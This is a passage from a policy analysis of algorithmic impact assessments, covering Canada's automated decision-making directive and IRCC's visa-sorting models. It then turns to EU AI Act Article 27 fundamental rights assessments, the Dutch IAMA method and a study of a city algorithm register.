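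*r* / 169 if *m* is below 61.6, or

0.85 × *r* / 169 if *m* is 61.6 or more.

A result of up to 25 per cent is level I, 26 to 50 per cent is level II, 51 to 75 per cent is level III, and anything higher is level IV. The table gives the main duties at each level under the 2023 version of the directive. Peer review and human involvement still depend on the level after the 2025 amendments.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
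|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus published documentation | As level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | Individual, with every refusal | As level II | As level II |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
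| Approval | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board |

Suppose a department builds software to decide applications for a disability benefit, and its answers to the impact assessment add up to 98 risk points, or 58 per cent. This puts the system at level III, so an official must make every final decision. The system stays at level III if the department has 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the department deducts 15 per cent of the risk score, which lowers it to 49.3 per cent. This moves the system to level II, where the software may refuse applicants on its own.

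The extra point might come from an audit trail or a completed privacy assessment. Both are useful, but neither can replace an official who notices that the software has misread a medical form. The deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision only when the raw score is between 51 and about 59 per cent, but in that range the most important protection in the directive may depend on a single point.

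A reasonable argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for safeguards, and good safeguards make wrong decisions less likely. But a department earns the points without having to show that its safeguards work, and they don't reduce the harm that a wrongful refusal does to the applicant. The secretariat could keep the incentive by letting a high mitigation score reduce the paperwork while still requiring a human decision.

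### What the total can hide

Adding up the points treats very different things as interchangeable. A department that gave the worst possible answer to every question about impact and about the decision, and scored nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which is level II. A real system would also score points for using personal data, but severe effects on people are not enough by themselves to require a human decision. For that, the department would need at least 26 more points from other questions, such as those about data and technology.

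The instructions also favour departments that know little about their own systems. A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. In the example, a team that did not know the answers to five questions worth four points each would score 78 instead of 98, or 46 per cent, which is level II even without the deduction.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has departments complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they should know more. But a department that has still not studied how its system affects disabled applicants can score lower than one that has done so and found a problem.

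### What the visa system may approve

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, uses trained models to sort applications for visitor visas. It began in 2018 with online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it updated those two models and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*.

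An officer normally has to judge whether an applicant is eligible and whether they are admissible. Eligibility includes whether they can pay for the trip and will leave afterwards, and admissibility includes security and criminal checks. The models pick out simple applications, such as some from people whose visits Canada has approved in the past ten years, and can mark these applicants as eligible. An officer then checks admissibility, may reconsider eligibility, and makes the final decision. All other applications are sorted by complexity and go to officers for a full assessment.

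The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system makes assessing eligibility 87 per cent faster for simple applications. To check the models, officers fully review a share of the applications that the models have selected for approval.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a peer review of the models by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The models are decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. Refusals were a small share of past cases, so the developers left some approvals out of the training data to balance the two outcomes. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

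Applicants do not get that advantage. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department keeps the rules internal to prevent fraud. Officers do not know the rules either. This protects their judgement from the model's influence, but it means they cannot tell an applicant why the model did not classify a case as simple.

The peer review is also out of date. It was done in 2018, a year before the directive, and IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The reviewers cannot have examined the third model, which IRCC introduced in 2022 for every country except China and India.

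### How an approval-only system can disadvantage people

A system that only approves people can still leave others worse off. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 900 from each should get a visa. The model correctly classifies 600 people from the first country as eligible, but only 200 from the second, perhaps because fewer applicants from the second have travelled to Canada before. Officers must then fully assess 400 applications from the first country and 800 from the second. Applicants from the second country are therefore twice as likely to go through the slower procedure, even though the same number from each country should get a visa.

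The sorting may also affect how officers see the remaining applications. In the first country, 100 of the original 1,000 applicants, or one in ten, should be refused a visa. Among the 400 whom the model did not approve, the share is one in four. An officer who gets used to this higher share may read an ordinary application more sceptically, even without seeing a score.

IRCC's quality check, which reviews approved applications, would miss both effects. It can show whether the model approves applications too readily, but not whether the model fails to identify simple cases from some countries more often than from others.

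### The published assessments

IRCC told parliament in *Q-1772* (2023) that it had published its assessment of the visitor-visa system on 21 January 2022, with an impact level of II. The department rated the impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the system only sorts applications and helps to approve them. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. The assessment mentions bias tests, change logs and records of overrides, but many of these documents are not public.

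IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives the points for each answer in the assessment of a similar system for work permits, under an earlier version of the questionnaire. The system sorts applications from people already in Canada and can declare the simple ones eligible, using only rules written by staff. It got 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points, which put it at level II without a deduction.

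Of the 52 points, 22 came from questions about data and 20 from the impact section. The department chose "little to no impact" for people's rights, their equality and dignity, their health and their economic interests, and each answer added one point. The system's connections to other computer systems added four points, as many as those four answers combined.

IRCC also answered that the stakes of the decisions were "very high". It gave their effects the lowest rating because it answered for the tool, which cannot refuse anybody, so the two ratings can both be true. But the question was about the effects of the decision, and a work permit can determine whether someone keeps a job.

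The answer about secrecy has a similar problem. IRCC scored no points for secrecy because its algorithm was not a trade secret, yet it stated elsewhere in the form that it may not disclose the rules to the public. The legal reason for the secrecy makes little difference to an applicant who wants to know why their application was not classed as simple.

Level II would have allowed the software to make the final decision on work permits and visitor visas, but IRCC chooses to leave that decision to officers. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives final approval in some cases under two other schemes, one for Ukrainians and one for electronic travel authorisations. An automatic approval is much less dangerous to the applicant than an automatic refusal, but the directive's rule on human decisions applies equally to both.

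### What applicants make of the system

Das and colleagues compared the official documents with what applicants write online. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. The researchers closely read the only three clusters that dealt specifically with visitor visas, which contained roughly 160 posts, or about 5 per cent of the total.

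One post was about a friend of the writer who applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He declared C$1,500 for his stay in Canada, and the officer refused the visa partly because his finances were insufficient. He had more money for the rest of his trip, but the form asked only about the transit. The refusal letter gave this reason but did not say how much money would have been enough, so the writer posted online to ask.

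Other applicants tried to work out how long they would wait. One saw the official estimate rise from around 210 days to more than 390, while another had received an answer after 270. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would hurt their future chances. People also wondered whether a United States visa would speed up processing.

The posts show that the official documents leave applicants guessing, but not what the models did. Nobody in these discussions knew how the software had sorted their application, and officers made all the refusals. People who got a visa quickly have little reason to ask for advice, and the researchers do not treat the posts as representative of all applicants.

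The system did not necessarily cause the delays, since automatic approvals may free officers to deal with complicated cases sooner. Das and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the questionnaire takes too little account of waiting as a harm. IRCC called the effects moderate and reversible, but someone whose visa arrives late may miss a family wedding or birth, and that cannot be reversed.

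### The federal AI register

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across the federal administration. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. It counted the kinds of systems and users, then examined the descriptions for what departments wrote about the software, the organisation around it and staff judgement.

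The register lists each system's name, purpose, main users, stage of development, capabilities and data sources. It also names the developer and any supplier, and shows whether the system uses personal information. A researcher or journalist can use it to find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it, which people affected by SyRI or the Dutch tax blacklist could hardly do.

The researchers found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, mainly to improve efficiency. The term "internal" can be misleading, because even a visa-sorting tool that only officials use affects people outside the government.

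The entries consistently left out how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. Das and colleagues argue that these omissions present AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions that people can contest. Someone reading about a risk score would not learn whether officials may override it, or how often they do so.

Some of the omissions may reflect the register's early stage. The Government of Canada assembled this version from existing material, including impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and plans to replace it after consulting the public. But the impact assessments already cover staff training and human decisions, so the government could have included that information for at least some systems.

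### Compliance and the limits of the form

The questionnaire is compulsory and public, and it costs little compared with a trial like the one in Dane County. Departments must describe their systems in the same order, so outsiders can compare them. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a model used in employment insurance work at level I, with a raw score of 30, so the model needs no peer review or notice. Scores are harder to compare across years because the government has changed the questions. The EU's separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights does not produce a score.

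IRCC's formal compliance looks good. The department lists nine automated decision-making tools, eight of which have a completed assessment. The ninth, for electronic travel authorisations, is exempt because it predates the requirement, although it is one of the two tools in which software can give final approval.

The list also shows how a department can treat influential software as outside the decision. IRCC considers an assessment unnecessary for tools that only assign applications to officers. Its assessment of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that gathers application information in one place, is still "in progress", although officers have used it since 2018. Lawyers worry that officers rely on this condensed information instead of reading the full application, and critics of the British asylum summaries have a similar concern.

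There is less evidence about compliance across the government. The 409 systems in the register cannot serve as the base for a compliance rate, because many do not help to make decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official approve a summary for each system and that the secretariat publish an annual overview. These proposals suggest that the existing checks were weak.

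A completed impact assessment form may still contain wrong answers, because the department that wants to use the system also answers the questions. Peer review can correct those answers only if the experts see the current system, and the 2018 review of the visa models could not ensure that they did.

Consultation counts for little in the calculation. A department that scored no points for consultation could still earn the other 67 mitigation points, 87 per cent of the total, and get the full deduction. For visitor visas, IRCC consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers, among others. Lawyers know many refused applicants but are less likely to meet people who cannot afford a lawyer.

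Departments also complete the assessment before most of the evidence exists. They must review it on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. In summer 2024, IRCC changed how it used automation for certain visitors as part of a campaign against fraud, according to a ministerial briefing (IRCC, 2025). The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that the record of the visa assessment was modified in January 2025, but the date does not show whether the department had reconsidered the effects on applicants.

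The secretariat's 2024 proposals would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. They also included new questions about whether a system works equally well for different groups and the harm to people it wrongly includes or overlooks. The current questionnaire covers performance for people with different personal characteristics. The answers will be useful only if departments measure that performance after launch.

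IRCC could test its claim of "little to no impact" without revealing its rules to fraudsters. For each country, it could publish the share of applicants the models classify as eligible, along with waiting times and refusal rates for everyone else. It could also mix the applications it already sends for full review into officers' normal work, without marking them as ones the model would have approved. If an officer refused one on eligibility grounds, either the model was too lenient or the officer was too strict, and a second officer could review the case before the applicant got an answer.

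## The European duty to assess fundamental rights

Public agencies in the European Union will also have to complete an impact assessment before they use certain AI systems. *Article 27* of the AI Act requires them to describe whom a system could harm, how, and what they would do about it. The duty begins on 2 December 2027. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it from 2 August 2026, the date many compliance guides still give.

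### What an agency has to assess

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses before they first use it. The list includes education, employment, policing, asylum and public benefits. It also includes systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, but these are exempt. Banks and insurers must also assess systems that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance.

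Suppose a city's housing agency has 2,000 applicants and 200 subsidised homes to give out each year. It plans to use a trained model that scores how likely each applicant is to become homeless within six months, and to offer homes to the highest scorers first. FRA counts housing among the public benefits on the list, so the agency would need an assessment. The table gives the six points the assessment must cover.

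| Required content | What the housing agency might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The model ranks applicants, and an officer offers homes from the top of the list |
| Period and frequency of use | Two years, with a new ranking every month |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Everyone on the waiting list, including families, disabled people and refugees |
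| Specific risks of harm to them | People who stay with friends get low scores because shelter records leave them out |
| Human oversight | Two senior officers can change an applicant's position after an interview |
| Measures if the harm occurs | A complaints desk, a fresh ranking by hand, and a manager who can switch the model off |

The agency may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one done by the system's supplier. This saves work when twenty towns buy the same software, but the supplier may not know that one of those towns has no shelter and so no shelter records. If any of the six points changes later, the agency must update its answers.

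The agency must also send the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It does not need the authority's approval, and Article 27 sets no level of harm at which the agency must give up the system. The Act's list of offences that carry large fines includes breaches of a deployer's duties under Article 26 but not breaches of Article 27. Each country decides how far to fine public bodies.

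Agencies will have to use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act. The template is still a draft. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026), the AI Office wrote it with FRA's help and will take comments until 15 January 2027. The office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

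Describing the risks properly may require data that agencies have been reluctant to use. An agency cannot test whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to that group. The 2026 amendment lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must protect these data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias, and the ban on sharing means outside researchers cannot repeat a test on the same records.

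### Systems that may escape the duty

A supplier can declare that a system on the list is not high-risk if the system meets one of four conditions, such as performing only "a preparatory task". FRA calls this exemption the filter and worries that suppliers, who apply it themselves, will interpret it too broadly. FRA gives the example of software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to help establish which country they come from. The task is arguably preparatory, but an uncorrected mistake could lead to someone being refused asylum. In some of FRA's interviews, people who worked with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

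The filter does not apply to systems that profile people, so most risk scores remain high-risk. A tool that summarises asylum interviews, like the one in Britain, would be more likely to qualify. The European Commission has drafted guidelines, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) suggests that the filter could be narrower than many suppliers expect. Suppliers must still register their use of the filter in an EU database, but since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a weak justification. Regulators can still ask for the full reasoning.

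### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

The oversight arrangements that an agency describes in its assessment must meet two other articles of the Act. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that builds the system, to design it so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its results, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, must comply with both.

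Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell people if the system helps to make decisions about them, so an applicant for housing would at least know that a score existed.

These rules cover a reviewer's authority, competence and information. They do not mention time, although a court might count it as part of the necessary support.

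Neither article requires an agency to measure whether its overseers notice wrong results. An agency has to describe its oversight arrangement, and Ben Green proposes that it should also have to show that the arrangement works. The housing agency could still check this by testing its officers on closed cases.

### Asking why an agency wants an algorithm

Article 27 applies when an agency intends to use a system, but the Dutch human rights and algorithms assessment (IAMA) begins earlier, while the agency is still deciding whether to use one. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. Managers, lawyers, data specialists and the staff who will use the algorithm discuss a series of questions together and record their answers.

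They begin with the problem the agency wants to solve, the aim of the algorithm and its legal basis. They then examine the data and the algorithm, how staff will use the results, and how the agency will inform people and check the system. Finally, they identify each fundamental right the algorithm affects and how seriously. They ask whether the algorithm achieves its aim, whether a less harmful method could achieve it, and whether the aim justifies the remaining harm.

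Managers at the housing agency might say they want the model because officers take too long to rank 2,000 applicants. In answering the opening questions, they would find that a faster ranking would not house more people, because the city has only 200 homes. The model is worth having only if it is better at finding the people in greatest need.

The questions about data would then expose a weakness, because the developers trained the model on past shelter registrations, which leave out people who sleep on a friend's sofa. The group would also have to work out what an officer should do when an applicant describes this situation at an interview, and how applicants can object to their position on the list.

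Suppose the agency follows up a year's 2,000 applicants and estimates that 300 would become homeless within six months without help. Of these, 200 would go to a shelter and 100 would stay with friends or relatives. The table compares how many of them would get a home under the existing points list, under the model, and under a mixed scheme in which caseworkers allocate 40 of the homes after interviews.

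| | Would go to a shelter (200) | Would stay with others (100) | Total housed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing points list | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Model for all 200 homes | 110 | 15 | 125 |
| Model for 160 homes, caseworkers for 40 | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The model would house 25 more people in urgent need than the points list does, but only half as many of those who are staying with others. If many people in this second group are women who have left violent partners, the agency may be discriminating indirectly by sex. The harm is serious because some of these women may have to return to their partners. The mixed scheme achieves most of the gain without leaving this group worse off than it is now, so the agency would struggle to show that it needs the model for all 200 homes.

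Choosing the mixed scheme over the model alone would still mean housing 20 fewer people who would go to a shelter, in return for housing 15 more who stay with others. IAMA cannot settle whether that is fair, but the agency has to write down why it considers the choice fair, and a councillor or judge can examine its reasons.

A related method assesses each right separately. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) advises EU-funded researchers but is not official guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the method rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without using numbers or averaging across rights. A severe effect on equal treatment would therefore remain visible even if the model hardly affected privacy.

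### The overlap with data protection

The housing agency could complete all six items in Article 27 without comparing the model with the points list. It will probably have to make part of that comparison anyway, because the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. That assessment must consider whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

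Under the 2026 amendment, an agency may copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights assessment, or refer to them. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form on a Catalan data protection website, combines the two assessments. This spares staff from answering the same question twice. But a data protection officer may concentrate on whether the agency needs each piece of data and how securely it stores it. Even if the data were secure, correct and relevant, the ranking could still disadvantage people who stay with friends.

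### What organisations do now

The organisations that FRA interviewed between summer 2024 and early 2025 were not prepared for such an assessment. None of the suppliers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, concludes that many of them do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically.

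Such interviews can identify a common weakness but not measure how common it is. Even if one organisation in ten did structured assessments, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in eight. FRA also conducted the interviews before the duty applied and before the AI Office had a template. Many interviewees were optimistic about the Act, and several said it helped suppliers assess risks and build better systems.

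Amsterdam's welfare model shows that an organisation can assess human rights and still build a biased system. An assessment before launch consists largely of predictions. The housing agency could predict in good faith that its two officers would help the applicants missing from the shelter records, then find out a year later that the officers had changed only three positions.

### What outsiders could learn about Avola

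The Netherlands has a national algorithm register that is meant to help citizens, their advocates, journalists and regulators check what the government does. Some cities have their own registers. In August 2026, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues examined how much a city's register reveals in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They chose an unnamed city whose register lists 18 algorithms in use and two it has retired.

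They concentrated on Avola, which the register labels high-risk. Caseworkers use it to check whether people qualify for welfare. The software applies the welfare laws as a set of rules that legal experts have checked, and the caseworker makes the final decision. The register entry describes the data, the laws, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. According to the entry, the city has also carried out a data protection assessment and an IAMA.

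The study's eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. After learning about Avola and the register, they drew maps of the whole arrangement. The researchers analysed these maps with an industrial safety method that treats accidents as failures of control and is used in fields such as aviation. The method examines who can influence what, what information they get back, and how each step could go wrong.

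Suppose parliament changes the rule on savings and the contractor updates Avola a month late. Caseworkers see only that some applicants do not qualify. When applicants complain, the complaints department corrects each case separately without telling the official who manages Avola. The rule in Avola stays wrong even though everyone has done their own job. A register entry that describes the software, the caseworker and the complaints procedure separately would not show that complaints fail to reach that official.

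The maps helped the researchers identify hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone. People might lose benefits they are entitled to, the system might get worse over time, and residents might be unable to contest a wrong decision. The study does not show that any of these harms has occurred. The researchers also did not involve Avola's developers or the welfare applicants, who might have pointed out other problems.

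More detail in the register might not help the public much. De Troya and colleagues cite the Rotterdam Court of Auditors, which found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. They also cite research suggesting that registers are useful inside government, because officials must take stock of their algorithms and the risks to fill in the entries. An ombudsman who knows what to look for may get more out of an entry than a claimant with an urgent problem.

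Article 27 may not apply to Avola, because the AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. But the 2026 amendment includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies, which makes the exclusion less clear. The city assessed Avola, which can affect someone's income, without waiting for a lawyer to settle the question.

### No duty to consult

The Avola study suggests that outsiders can help an agency notice risks, but Article 27 does not require agencies to consult them. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, consulting affected groups, independent experts and civil society is only recommended. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would have required more, including a description of the specific risks to marginalised people and a detailed plan to reduce the harm. An agency that could not produce such a plan would have had to give up the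 system.

Supporters of a lighter duty can point out that a small town has few staff to organise consultations, and that an agency can consult people and still ignore what they say. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare model against the advice of benefit recipients, although their comments did change the design. The GDPR already requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate" as part of a data protection assessment, so an agency that combines this with its fundamental rights assessment has a good opportunity to consult them.

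The public will see the full assessment only if the agency chooses to publish it. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists registration in the EU database among a deployer's duties, and public bodies have to include a summary of their findings there. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can investigate by getting the documents they need through the market surveillance authority, but they must first suspect that something is wrong.

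Governments and agencies could decide to do more than the AI Act requires. The main legal objection is that the Act sets common rules for the EU's internal market, so a country may not add requirements for products that already comply. A supplier that lost a city contract after an unusually strict assessment might complain that the city had blocked its product.

One answer is that the Act regulates which systems a supplier may sell, while a city remains free to decide whether it wants one. Under EU law on trade in goods, a rule that closes all shops on Sundays usually does not count as a trade barrier, even if it reduces sales of imported goods, because it treats all sellers alike. By the same reasoning, a city that puts every supplier's system through a demanding assessment, or uses no AI for housing at all, is making a choice about its own work. The argument is persuasive, but courts have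 not yet tested it, and it would be weaker if a city applied the stricter assessment only to foreign suppliers.

Agencies that want to do more than the law requires already have some guidance. The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published a guide in 2025 that treats consulting affected people as part of the assessment, and Mantelero also covers participation. But an agency with a tight budget may well treat the legal minimum as sufficient.

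### The case for and against the delay

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and it feared compliance would become much more expensive. This concern was reasonable, because in August 2026 an agency would have had no template for its assessment and, in some countries, no working authority to send it to.

These reasons apply more to the companies that build AI systems than to the agencies that use them. A supplier needs to know which technical standard its product has to meet, but the housing agency can find out without a standard that its records leave out people who stay with friends. Dutch agencies have also had IAMA since 2021. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

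The delay also lets more systems run for years without an assessment. Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendment kept that deadline but moved the start of the rules, giving agencies 16 more months to launch systems that qualify for the exemption.

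If the housing agency launched its model on 1 November 2027, it could wait 33 months and give out about 550 homes before it had to assess anything under Article 27. The exemption also seems to cover later copies of the same product. A second city that adopted the unchanged software in 2029 could therefore wait until August 2030 too.

Data protection law applies throughout, with its own impact assessment and limits on automated decisions, so the agency could not ignore the risks until then. Rautio advises governments, suppliers and deployers to start preparing whatever the final dates are. The draft template follows the six points of Article 27, which the amendment left unchanged, so the housing agency could write its assessment now and transfer most of the answers to the final form.
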